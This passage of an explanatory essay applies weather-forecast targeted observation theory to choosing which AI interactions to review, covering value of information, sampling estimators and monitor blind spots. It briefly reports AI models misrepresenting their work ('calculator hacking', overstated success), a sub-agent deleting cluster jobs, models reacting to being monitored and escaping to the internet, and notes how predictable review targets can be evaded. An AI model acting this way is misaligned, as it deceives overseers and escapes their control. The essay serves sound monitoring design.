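| Atlantic, winter | 4.96 | 3.88 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Atlantic, summer | 5.14 | 4.92 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

In the Atlantic in winter, with full coverage, removing targeted data had almost the same effect as removing random data. The Atlantic area was 20 degrees of longitude narrower than the Pacific one, so a random circle was more likely to overlap the target. Europe is also closer to the well-observed air over North America, which limits the damage from any gap in observations between them.

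Buizza and colleagues suggest that targets differ less from random areas in summer because the leading singular vectors stand out less from the rest and are less concentrated in the storm track. Their singular vectors also left out moist processes, which matter more in summer.

In the Pacific in summer, removing the random data slightly improved the forecasts. The improvement was not statistically significant, but observations can make forecasts worse. Hu (2025), in *On methods for assessment of the value of observations in convection‐permitting*, attributes this to random measurement errors and imperfect assimilation. When a forecast has almost no error left for a reading to correct, a small fault in how the system uses that reading can outweigh its benefit.

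### Fixed targets and daily targets

Random placement is a low standard because planners already know the storm track matters more than the rest of the ocean. The team therefore also tested a fixed target of the same size, found by averaging the winter's daily targets. They ran this test only for the Pacific in winter, with no other observations over the ocean.

The fixed target reduced the two-day error by 20.9%, compared with 27.5% for daily targets and 15.7% for random areas. It gave 44% of the daily targets' advantage over random areas without daily calculation. For the one-day error, the fixed and daily targets did not differ significantly. Buizza and colleagues consider daily updating important but say that planners should weigh its benefit against its cost.

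The test somewhat favored the fixed target. The team set it by averaging the targets from the same winter they tested it on, whereas a planner would have to choose the area before the winter began.

### Diminishing returns

In the first section's example, one reading over the Pacific reduced the error variance by 3.2, from 4 to 0.8. A second reading of the same quality would reduce it by only 0.36, and a third by 0.14, although all three cost the same.

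The assimilation system also affects how quickly the returns diminish. *The value of targeted observations Part I* (Kelly, Thépaut and colleagues, 2007) compares two systems that ECMWF had used. The older one, 3D-Var, corrects the background at a single time. The newer one, 4D-Var, finds the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations over 12 hours, each at the time it was made, which lets it carry information from well-observed areas into gaps.

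Kelly and colleagues illustrate the difference with an idealised curve for each system. It shows how much the analysis improves, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the number of observations grows:

| Observations added | Improvement with 3D-Var | Improvement with 4D-Var |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 25 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| From 125 to 150 | 0.048 | 0.017 |

The two systems perform equally poorly with no observations and would perform equally well with unlimited observations, so the one that improves faster at first must improve more slowly later. 4D-Var gains 1.5 times as much as the other system from the first 25 observations, but only about a third as much from the last 25.

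The units are arbitrary, and the researchers drew the curves from experience instead of fitting them to data. They judge that the real network was at about 150 on this scale. Their experiments support the general shape at that end. When they removed all the Pacific data in winter, 3D-Var forecasts for North America worsened more than 4D-Var forecasts, and bad failures were more common. 4D-Var was more accurate with or without the Pacific data. The 2008 typhoon flights fit the same pattern, because the dropsondes helped the American and Korean systems much more than ECMWF's.

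An observation can therefore lose value when the forecasting centre improves its software, even if the instrument and the weather stay the same. Buizza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that targeting needs more accurate assimilation systems to be worthwhile. Both claims can be true because better software can have two effects. It can spread existing information better, which leaves less for a new reading to add, and it can estimate the day's background errors better, which gives that reading a more suitable weight. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

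### When tropical cyclones move into the middle latitudes

A seasonal average can hide short periods when targeting matters much more. A tropical cyclone moving towards the pole can turn into an ordinary mid-latitude storm and disturb the jet stream, with effects far downstream. Cardinali, Buizza and colleagues (2007), in *The value of targeted observations Part III*, repeated the removal experiments over the Atlantic for four periods when this happened. The table shows how much the two-day error over Europe rose, as a percentage of the error with full coverage.

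| Period | Days | Without targeted data | Without random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | 8 | +8.1% | +1.4% |
| September 2003 | 4 | +6.0% | −3.9% |
| August 2005 | 8 | +12.9% | +2.1% |
| September 2005 | 23 | +3.3% | +1.5% |
| Summer 2004, for comparison | 90 | +3.6% | +1.6% |
| Winter 2003–04, for comparison | 90 | +3.0% | +2.6% |

In August 2005, when Hurricane Irene made this transition, losing the targeted data raised the error by about 13%, six times as much as losing the random data. The effect was also visible on the forecast map for 11 August 2002, during severe flooding in central Europe. The forecast without targeted data had a low with a central pressure of 1000 hectopascals, while the forecast without random data had a low of 995 hectopascals and a surface pattern close to that of the full-coverage forecast.

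September 2005 had four such cyclones but little extra benefit from targeting, so the presence of a cyclone was not enough on its own. The jet stream ran almost straight from west to east and was less unstable. Of the two cyclones that interacted with it, one went too far north and the other faded near America.

These results come from very short periods that Cardinali and colleagues chose because they expected large effects. They also examined November 2002, a stormy month, but left it out of their table because the results matched the ordinary seasonal ones. This selection resembles the biased choice of cases that the same team had criticised in earlier campaigns. The 13% is best read as the benefit targeting can bring in a favourable week, and a planner would still have to recognise such a week in advance.

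Cardinali and colleagues recommend targeting continuously while this kind of weather lasts, instead of flying whenever a forecast shows an extreme event, which often doesn't happen. Their evidence fits that advice, since they removed data twice a day throughout each period, but they did not compare continuous targeting with flights for single storms.

### Is removing data a fair substitute for adding it?

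Someone planning a flight wants to know what new observations would add to the existing network, but the removal experiments measure how much the forecast depends on data the network already has.

Buizza and colleagues argue that removal gives an upper limit on the average benefit of adding data. New observations would add to a network even fuller than the one in the experiments, so diminishing returns should make them less useful than the data the team removed. The team also removed every observation in a large area twice a day for months, while a campaign adds only a few dozen soundings on some days of the week. In a few extra runs with a target half the size, the effect was very small.

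The limit holds only if the new observations are of the same kind and quality as the old ones. A dropsonde that measures wind and humidity below thick cloud may supply data that no satellite in the experiment could, and its benefit could then exceed the limit. ECMWF's *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system* (2019) similarly warns that removal experiments reflect how a centre uses its present observations and do not predict performance in a changed network. The limit also applies only to the average benefit, and a single flight can do much better.

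ECMWF later directly tested the effect of adding observations, using satellite data over the Southern Hemisphere. Its system normally discards many satellite readings so that those it keeps are about 1.25 degrees apart. In *Impact of increased satellite data density in areas most sensitive to forecast*, Bauer, Buizza and colleagues (2010) halved that spacing, either everywhere or over 15% of the hemisphere. They chose the 15% by daily singular vectors, by the average singular-vector areas of 2007, or at random.

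From December 2008 to February 2009, the daily targets gave the best forecasts of the three placements. Beyond three days, these forecasts were about as good as those made with dense data everywhere, even though the team checked all the forecasts against analyses from the dense-data run, which should have favoured that run. But from July to September 2008, the results were closer to neutral. The 2007 average was also a poorer guide to the sensitive areas in those months, so a fixed target from an earlier year is risky.

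Adding observations can therefore improve forecasts even where coverage is already good, but not reliably. The average benefit in the removal experiments was also modest compared with ordinary progress in forecasting. Buizza (2007), in *The value of targeted observations*, compares it with the improvement in ECMWF's two-day forecasts between 1995 and 2005, which was about 3.6% a year. Removing the targeted data from the full-coverage baseline made forecasts 6.5% worse in the Pacific winter, equivalent to nearly two years of progress, and between 2% and 3.6% worse in the other three cases. Since removing data from such large areas had only these effects, it is less surprising that the 2011 flights showed no significant gain.

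### Relative and absolute value

In the Pacific in winter, targeted data were 1.8 times as valuable as random data when the ocean had no other observations and about seven times as valuable when coverage was full. As coverage increased, the value of the targeted data fell from 7.56 metres to 1.10 metres. The ratio clearly rose, but the sevenfold figure is imprecise because the random data's value at full coverage was only 0.15 metres, so a small error in it would change the ratio a lot.

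The formula for expected error reduction offers one explanation. If the forecast is equally sensitive to two places, the value of measuring each depends only on its error variance $P$ and the instrument's error variance $r$:

$$\frac{P^2}{P + r}$$

When $P$ is much larger than $r$, this is roughly $P$, so measuring a place with twice the variance removes about twice as much. When $P$ is much smaller than $r$, it is roughly $P^2/r$, so measuring that place removes about four times as much. Suppose the variances are 8 and 4, and $r$ is 1. Measuring the two places removes 7.1 and 3.2, a ratio of 2.2. If other instruments first cut both variances to a twentieth, measuring the places removes only 0.114 and 0.033. The ratio rises to 3.4, but the advantage of choosing the better place falls from 3.9 to 0.08.

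The ratio may not rise. If the existing network makes both places equally well known, this advantage disappears and only differences in sensitivity remain. In the Atlantic in winter, the ratio fell slightly, from 1.3 to 1.2. It is more likely to rise where errors in the sensitive area grow back quickly between observations, which keeps it less well known than its surroundings.

As coverage improves, the relative advantage of targeting can grow while its absolute value shrinks. Planners need the absolute value to decide whether to pay for an aircraft, and the relative advantage to decide where to send it once they have paid for it.

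## Which parts of the theory apply to AI monitoring

A monitoring team decides how many reviews to pay for and which interactions to review, just as flight planners decide whether to fly and where. No published work appears to apply targeted observation theory to AI monitoring, so the correspondence in this table is an inference.

| Element | Weather forecasting | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown state | Wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every grid point | True rate and kind of misbehaviour in each deployment |
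| Background | The previous forecast | Estimate from pre-release tests and past audits |
| Observation | A dropsonde reading | A reviewed interaction |
| Observation error | Instrument error | Reviewer or monitor error |
| Sensitivity | Effect of a small initial error on the forecast | Effect of an error in one estimated rate on the expected harm |
| Verification region | A place and time | The decision that the review should inform |

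The unknown state includes the rest of the AI system as well as the model's own tendencies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that failures can also come from other parts of the system or from how its parts fit together. For example, a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it has permission to delete files.

Observation error also takes a different form in AI monitoring. A dropsonde's temperature reading might be off by half a degree, and one variance describes such errors well enough. A reviewer who gives a verdict can miss a harmful case or flag a harmless one. These mistakes have different consequences, so the team needs both recall and the false-alarm rate to describe the reviewer's errors.

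The difference in the last row changes the mathematics most. Forecasters can treat a lower error variance as a benefit in itself because thousands of people will use the forecast for purposes the forecasters don't know. A monitoring team usually has a particular decision to make, such as whether to restrict an agent, and a review helps only if it improves that decision.

### The value of information

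The measure that fits this case is the *value of information*, the amount by which a finding is expected to reduce the loss from a decision. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, which applies it to the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to the work of Raiffa and Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. It takes the place of the expected reduction in variance:

$$\text{VoI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}\,[L(a,\theta)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}\,[L(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]$$

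Here $\theta$ is the unknown state, $a$ is an action the company could take, $L$ is the resulting loss, and $s$ is what the review finds. The first term is the expected loss if the company decides now. The second is the expected loss if it decides after the review, averaged over everything the review might find.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing harm that would cost a company 100, and that restricting the agent costs 10 and prevents the harm. Leaving the agent alone has an expected loss of 5, so without an audit the company would leave it alone. A perfect audit would find the problem in the 5% of cases where it exists. The company would then lose 10 instead of 100, so the audit is worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. An audit with 60% recall and no false alarms would find the problem in 3% of cases, so it is worth 0.03 × 90 = 2.7.

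Neither audit has any value if no finding would change the decision, for example because the company has promised the agent to a large customer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the practical value of tests for dangerous capabilities depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities can override an accurate result.

The company should restrict the agent when the probability of harm exceeds 10%, which is the cost of restriction divided by the cost of the harm. The next table uses the same costs to show what audits are worth at different starting probabilities. The second column gives the variance of a variable that is 1 if the harm would occur and 0 otherwise. A perfect audit removes all of this variance.

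| Probability of harm | Variance removed by a perfect audit | Value of a perfect audit | Value with 60% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0 |

A team that ranked agents by variance would first audit the one with a 50% chance of harm, but the perfect audit is worth most at 10%, where the company is undecided about restricting the agent. An audit that misses many cases can justify restricting a trusted agent but not clearing a suspected one. At 50%, for example, the weaker audit is worth nothing because a clean result still leaves a 29% chance of harm, so the company would restrict the agent anyway.

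*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves the general result and uses it to allocate scarce human review. It shows that the value of a second opinion equals the expected loss from keeping the original decision after hearing that opinion. An opinion that never changes which action is best therefore has no value, no matter how much it improves the prediction.

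They tested this with an AI classifier for chest X-rays and five radiologists, who looked for five conditions in 500 images. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the cases where a radiologist's opinion most improved the prediction also tended to be those where it was most useful for the decision. They then kept the same images and opinions but raised the decision threshold to a probability of 5/6, where the classifier's estimates were sparse. In 97% of the cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion now had no estimated value for the decision.

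This is a reason not to choose transcripts for review simply because two monitors disagree about them. However, Shah and colleagues' method needs well-calibrated probabilities. In a simulation, they distorted the model's starting probabilities enough to turn 5% into about 12%. Around half the cases with no decision value then appeared to have some.

#### What false alarms cost

An audit that catches more harmful cases can be worth less if it raises more false alarms. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares two ways of checking 149 recorded agent runs, 81 of them unsafe. In the full audit, a language model examined every action, while in the selective audit it examined only the actions flagged by a cheaper gate.

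| | Full audit | Selective audit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| False alarms among safe runs | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Average tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Value in the 5% example | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The last row applies these error rates to the earlier example, with the company now deciding whether to stop a single run. The selective audit is worth slightly more because it raises fewer false alarms, 95% of runs are safe, and stopping a safe run costs 10. If more than about 7% of runs were harmful, the full audit would be worth more. The ranking is uncertain because the difference in false alarms comes from only four of the 68 safe runs, but the selective audit's saving in tokens is large enough to matter either way.

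The formula gives the value of a finding to a company that makes the best possible use of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore treats the value of information as an upper limit on what the information is worth to people who follow a worse decision rule. A team can also underestimate the value by leaving out decisions that the finding could improve. The same audit might help engineers repair the agent or improve a monitor, and those decisions belong in the calculation.

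### Forecasting without a tested model

AI auditors have no model as good as the ones weather services use. Weather services have compared their forecasts with the actual weather every day for decades, and their models describe how an error in one place spreads to others.

The closest counterpart is a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations from an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. Automated graders then count the misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often it will occur after release. The researchers tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

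Half of the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. Of 13 large changes that OpenAI's older tests could also have predicted, the simulation got the direction right for 12 and the older tests for 7.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same. Weather forecasters call this a persistence forecast, and beating it is one of the lowest standards they set for a model. The simulation did better on the rates that changed a lot, but many hardly changed. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

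Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without these differences, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more reliable. The method would still predict only how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs and would not show how one failure leads to another.

A monitoring team can still use such forecasts as its background and estimate their uncertainty from past errors. If the simulation predicts 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the true rate would typically be between about 7 and 15, with a small chance that it is far higher. The estimate also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of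 this.

The sensitivity calculation also partly applies, and for many decisions it is far easier than in weather forecasting. If the team wants to estimate the expected harm over the next month, each deployment contributes its number of tasks multiplied by its rate of harmful cases and the severity of each case. The sensitivity to an error in the rate is then the number of tasks multiplied by the severity. If the team underestimates the rate by one in 10,000, its estimate will be 1,000 cases too low for a deployment with 10 million tasks a month, and 10 cases too low for one with 100,000. The team doesn't need an adjoint model because it is adding up separate harms instead of following one error as it spreads.

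Errors do spread when several agents use each other's work. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, place a limited number of audits in such a system, and theirs is the closest published method to targeted observation. They draw a graph that shows which outputs depend on which, and give each output $u$ a weight:

$$w(u) = (\text{rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced } u) \times (1 + \text{number of later outputs that depend on } u)$$

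The first factor, the number of rounds since the agent's last audit, corresponds roughly to the background error, since less is known about an agent that nobody has checked recently. The second, which increases with the number of later outputs that depend on this one, corresponds to sensitivity. An output has a weight of 10 if its agent was audited one round ago and nine later outputs depend on it, or if its agent was audited five rounds ago and only one later output depends on it.

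The scheduler adds up the weights of the unchecked work behind each output, then uses greedy selection, as flight planners do, to choose the audits that reduce the total most.

In a benchmark of coordination problems, malicious agents reduced the average score from 0.82 to 0.44. BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82 using about 54,500 tokens. PeerGuard, which inspects agents in every round, reached 0.84 using 65,800 tokens. The comparison supports selective auditing, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in tokens came from placing audits well, because the two methods also carry out their audits differently.

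Wang and colleagues also use much cruder weights than forecasters do. They assume that doubling the time since an audit doubles the risk, and that every dependent output matters equally. A team with enough past audits could replace both assumptions with measured error rates.

### Systems that react to being observed

Unlike a storm observed by aircraft, AI models and their users can react to being monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, and that telling it about a monitor can change what it writes. A user who learns that long conversations attract review can spread a harmful request over several short ones.

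The formula for expected error reduction implicitly treats the background errors as fixed while planners compare possible flights. This assumption is natural in meteorology, but it fails in AI monitoring if the people or models under review can predict where reviewers will look, because the choice of target then changes what reviewers will find there. In that case, a clean result from a well-known target is weak evidence about the rest of the traffic.

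Suppose people can send harmful requests through either of two products, and the team can review only one each day. If the team always reviews the product with the higher score, and misusers find out, they will use the other one and the team will catch none of their requests. If the team tosses a coin each day to choose, it will catch half of the requests on average, whichever product the misusers use. The best fixed target can therefore be worse than an unpredictable one. This never happens with a storm, because the choice of where to observe it doesn't affect its path.

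Much misbehaviour is accidental. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction isn't trying to avoid review, so the team can target such failures much as forecasters target storms. For deliberate misuse or a deceptive model, expected error reduction is still a useful starting point, but the team also needs to make some selections unpredictable and keep its scoring rules secret.

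Reactions to monitoring can also help the company. If the chance of a review discourages misuse, reviewing prevents harm even when reviewers find nothing. The value-of-information formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only the value of what the company learns.

### Rare and discrete harms

Forecast errors in wind or temperature are roughly bell-shaped because many small errors add up. Moderate errors are common, and the variance gives a good idea of how often large ones occur. Serious AI harms, however, are rare and discrete. An agent either uploads a customer's private data to a public site or it doesn't, and we can learn little about the worst session from the average over thousands of uneventful ones.

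OpenAI's system card describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The company's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs, about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. A reviewer who read 50 runs chosen at random from the simulation would have about a 3% chance of seeing any of the 34.

OpenAI says that the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For harms rarer than this, the background has to come from tests designed to provoke the harm or from expert judgement.

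The regression formula does not require bell-shaped errors, so a team can use it to estimate a common quantity, such as the share of sessions in which an agent overstates its success. Flight planners can list all their targets in advance when errors are bell-shaped, but when harms are rare, nearly all the information comes from the few reviews that find something.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has a fault that causes harm in one task out of 1,000, and a 95% chance that it has no such fault. Reviewers choose tasks at random and never make mistakes. After 100 clean reviews, the probability of the fault falls only from 5% to 4.5%, while finding a single harmful task would raise it to 100%. The team should therefore revise its review plan as soon as it finds a harmful task, instead of finishing a list it drew up earlier.

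About 916 reviews would give a 60% chance of finding the fault. With the earlier costs, those reviews would be worth 2.7 units in total. If one unit is $10,000, the harm costs $1 million and the reviews are worth $27,000, or about $29 each. Another 916 reviews would raise the chance of finding the fault to 84% but would be worth only about $12 each. A company that pays $20 per review should buy the first set but not the second.

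These amounts depend heavily on the 5% probability of harm, which may be little more than a guess when the harm is rare. If the probability is too low for the company to restrict the agent, the value of these reviews is proportional to it. At a true probability of 1%, each review in the first set is worth about $6, and the company shouldn't buy the set. Errors in the estimates affect the ranking of targets less than the size of the budget. A team that overestimates the risk by the same factor for every agent below the restriction level will spend too much on review but still choose the right agents first.

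### Records that already exist

In weather forecasting, an aircraft sent over the Pacific collects a measurement that would not otherwise exist. Many AI companies, by contrast, already have the transcripts or action logs, and examining them takes most of the resources. For example, OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its products and says this takes significant compute.

Reviewers can avoid some of the practical failures of the field campaigns. They can choose their targets after the event, so they don't have to predict days in advance what will be worth measuring. They can also go back to old transcripts when someone discovers a new kind of failure, if the company has kept them.

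Targeting is also easier to test in AI monitoring because the records already exist. ECMWF needed months of separate forecast runs to compare targeted with random data. A monitoring team can choose some transcripts by score and others at random, review both sets and compare the findings.

In ECMWF's experiments, targeted data added much less when the ocean was already fully observed than when it had no other observations. Similarly, if a cheap monitor has already scored every transcript, expert reviews may add little where the monitor is reliable. They should add more where it has a blind spot, such as a language it handles badly, because its scores there may all be wrong in the same way.

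Many transcripts do not contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested methods for detecting failures in recorded agent runs, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the complete record of each run, the best method scored 0.85 on one set of programming tasks but only 0.67 on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In another test, on 126 failed runs, the best method identified the step responsible in 45% of them.

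Zhao and colleagues point out that such a score cannot distinguish a weak method from a record that lacked the necessary evidence. A better reviewer can fix only the first problem. In the comparison of full and selective audits, for instance, some of the selective audit's misses occurred because the records identified each click by a number and omitted the text on the button, so a reviewer could not tell whether the agent pressed "Cancel" or "Delete". Similarly, in weather forecasting, if a satellite cannot observe through cloud, spending more time on its images will not reveal the wind below.

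Spending on better records may therefore be more useful than spending on more reviews. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that auditors can partly substitute model access, data and computing power for one another. Data and computing power mattered more in traditional fairness audits, and model access mattered more for detecting manipulation and lies. They also found that extra access can bring diminishing returns, so a team should compare further improvements in access with another batch of reviews, much as planners compare a second flight with better use of the satellites they already have.

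## Choosing which AI interactions to review

Which interactions a team should review depends on its goal. It may want to find harmful cases, so that it can suspend an account or repair an agent, or to estimate how many there are. To find cases, reviewers should read the interactions that look most suspicious. To estimate the total, they also have to read interactions that look harmless, and they will find nothing in nearly all of them.

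The same split exists in model testing. According to *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), active testing, which chooses test cases selectively, is usually used to estimate a model's performance efficiently. The study instead ranks prompts by how likely further runs are to expose a hidden failure.

The two aims conflict more when the harm is rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions in a public dataset. A random sample of 500 sessions would contain about nine of these cases, which is enough to study the failure and estimate its rate at roughly 1 to 3%. Much rarer events need a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic searched that many transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, flagged 9.2 million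 for closer review, and found four such models.

### Five hundred reviews

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 interactions. Of the flagged interactions, 200 are harmful. Another 99 harmful interactions are among the 99,000 that the monitor did not flag, though the team doesn't know this. The team can review only 500 interactions. Assume for now that its reviewers make no mistakes.

If reviewers read 500 of the flagged interactions, they find about 100 harmful cases and can infer that the flagged group contains about 200. They learn nothing about the other 99,000 interactions, which might contain no harmful cases or thousands. If they instead draw 500 at random from all 100,000, they find about 1.5 harmful cases on average.

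Splitting the budget, with 250 random reviews in each group, finds about 50 cases among the flagged interactions. The unflagged sample will probably be clean, because at a true rate of one in 1,000 this happens 78% of the time. A clean sample doesn't mean that the unflagged group is clean, but it does limit how bad the group is likely to be. If a share $p$ of the group is harmful, the chance that $n$ random reviews all come back clean is

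$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The probability of a clean sample falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, which gives a 95% upper bound of $3/n$ on the true rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 250 clean reviews, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%, which is roughly 1,190 harmful cases among the 99,000. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would have been less than 5% likely.

The bound is twelve times the true rate of 0.1%, and it shrinks slowly. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 reviews with no harmful cases among them. But a sample that large would contain about three harmful cases on average, and would have only a one in twenty chance of containing none.

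### Why checking the flags is not enough

Reading only flagged cases measures *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. A monitor can have high precision and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) gives an example from economics, in which a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Its false-positive rate was below 1%, so checking only the postings it labelled remote would have been reassuring, even though it missed 55% of the remote jobs.

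The remote jobs the model missed also paid about 8% more than otherwise comparable remote jobs. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Better-paid jobs have longer postings, so the model missed more of them. A monitor might similarly catch crude misuse and miss careful misuse, and the flagged cases would then mislead the team about the kind of harm as well as the amount.

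The selective audit described in the previous section had the same weakness before its developers tuned the gate and the auditor's instructions. At that point it flagged 37% of unsafe agent runs and 13.2% of safe ones, according to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. That is about 39 flagged runs, of which 30 were unsafe. Someone who checked only those 39 would have thought the audit reasonably good, although it had missed 51 of the 81 unsafe runs.

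Anthropic's review of 133 million contractor exchanges, described earlier, has a similar gap. The Next Web reports that besides the final 62 transcripts, staff read 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming exercises, but the model had flagged those too. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would have helped, but even if staff had read 3,000 and found no harm, 0.1% of the exchanges, or 133,000, could still have involved harm.

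### Targeting without biasing the estimate

The split sample can give an unbiased estimate of the total as well as a bound, provided the team records the inclusion probability of every interaction it reviews. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* divides each finding by that probability:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if interaction $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability. A harmful interaction with a one-in-four chance of review counts as four when reviewed and zero otherwise, so it contributes one on average. The same is true for any probability above zero, so the team can favour suspicious interactions as heavily as it likes without biasing the estimate, although this may make the estimate less precise.

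In the example, each harmful case found among the flagged interactions counts as 4, and each one found among the unflagged counts as 99,000/250, or 396. The estimate averages 50 × 4 + 0.25 × 396 = 299, the true total, but no single batch is likely to give a figure near 299. The estimate is about 200 when the unflagged sample contains no harmful cases and about 600 when it contains one, which happens about one time in five. The team should report the upper bound along with the estimate, or pool several batches.

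The table compares ways of allocating the 500 reviews. The last column shows how far the estimate typically is from the true total of 299.

| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Harmful cases found | Typical error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100 | No estimate possible |
| 490 | 10 | 98 | 990 |
| 400 | 100 | 80 | 313 |
| 250 | 250 | 50 | 199 |
| 57 | 443 | 12 | 157 |
| 500 drawn uniformly from all interactions | – | 1.5 | 244 |

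The even split finds more cases than the uniform sample and estimates the total more accurately, so a team that knows which interactions its monitor flagged has little reason to sample uniformly. The 57–443 split gives the most accurate total. It follows a rule published by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, which allocates reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Compared with the even split, however, it reduces the typical error only from 199 to 157 and finds 38 fewer cases.

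The gain from unequal sampling depends on how different the groups are. For ordinary quality ratings, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that reviewing two groups at different rates saves at most 12.9% of the human reviews, even when the AI judge is reliable for one group and poor for the other. In the example above, about 210 reviews allocated in Neyman's proportions would match the accuracy of 500 reviews sampled uniformly. The saving is much larger there because a fifth of the flagged interactions are harmful, compared with a thousandth of the rest.

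*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used this kind of design to check software that removes names, race and other identifying details from documents for race-blind charging decisions. A human could read about 100 of the 4,879 documents. The researchers gave each short document a 3.84% chance of selection and each long one a 0.715% chance, so a short document stood for about 26 others and a long one for about 140. They made a separate random draw for each document, so the sample had 103 documents instead of the planned 100. The estimator allows for this because it uses the selection probabilities, not the final count.

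#### Interactions with no chance of review

Weighting cannot correct for interactions whose inclusion probability is zero. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Their estimate would not have included this session, no matter how many monitored sessions they had reviewed.

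A company can monitor almost everything and still have the same gap in human review. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitors more than 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic, but that humans see only the interactions that appear problematic. If interactions reach reviewers only in this way, one that the monitor wrongly passes has no chance of human review, and the company needs another way to measure what the monitor misses.

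#### Using the monitor's scores in the estimate

The monitor's scores can also improve the estimate after the sample has been drawn up. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, start from a prediction $m_i$ for every item and use the human reviews to correct it:

$$\tilde{y}_i = m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - m_i)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if a human reviewed item $i$ and 0 otherwise. The formula starts with the model's prediction for each item. If a human reviewed the item, it adds the model's error, scaled up to represent similar items that nobody reviewed. The resulting estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, but better predictions make it more precise because the errors being scaled up are smaller.

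In the 500-review example, using the bare flag as the prediction changes nothing, because the team has already divided the interactions by flag, but a graded score can help. Wang and Li compared the two kinds of prediction on three sets of text, using three language models. Keeping the models' probabilities instead of only their chosen category reduced the error of the corrected results by 3 to 21%. On hate-speech comments, though, correcting the raw probabilities gave a larger error than using the human labels alone for two of the three models. Adding a step that learned from the human labels how to use the probabilities gave a smaller error than human labels alone in all nine cases.

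### Measuring harmful content at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. User reports are a poor substitute because many people who see such content don't report it, and some were looking for it in the first place.

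Each day the system draws a random sample of posts, in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

$$w = C\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

$C$ is the number of views, and $s$ is a risk score from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and is 1 in normal operation. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives even a post with a score of zero some chance of selection. Suppose two posts have the same number of views, but one scores 0.8 and the other 0.02. The first is 40 times as likely to enter the sample, and a violation found in the second counts 40 times as much.

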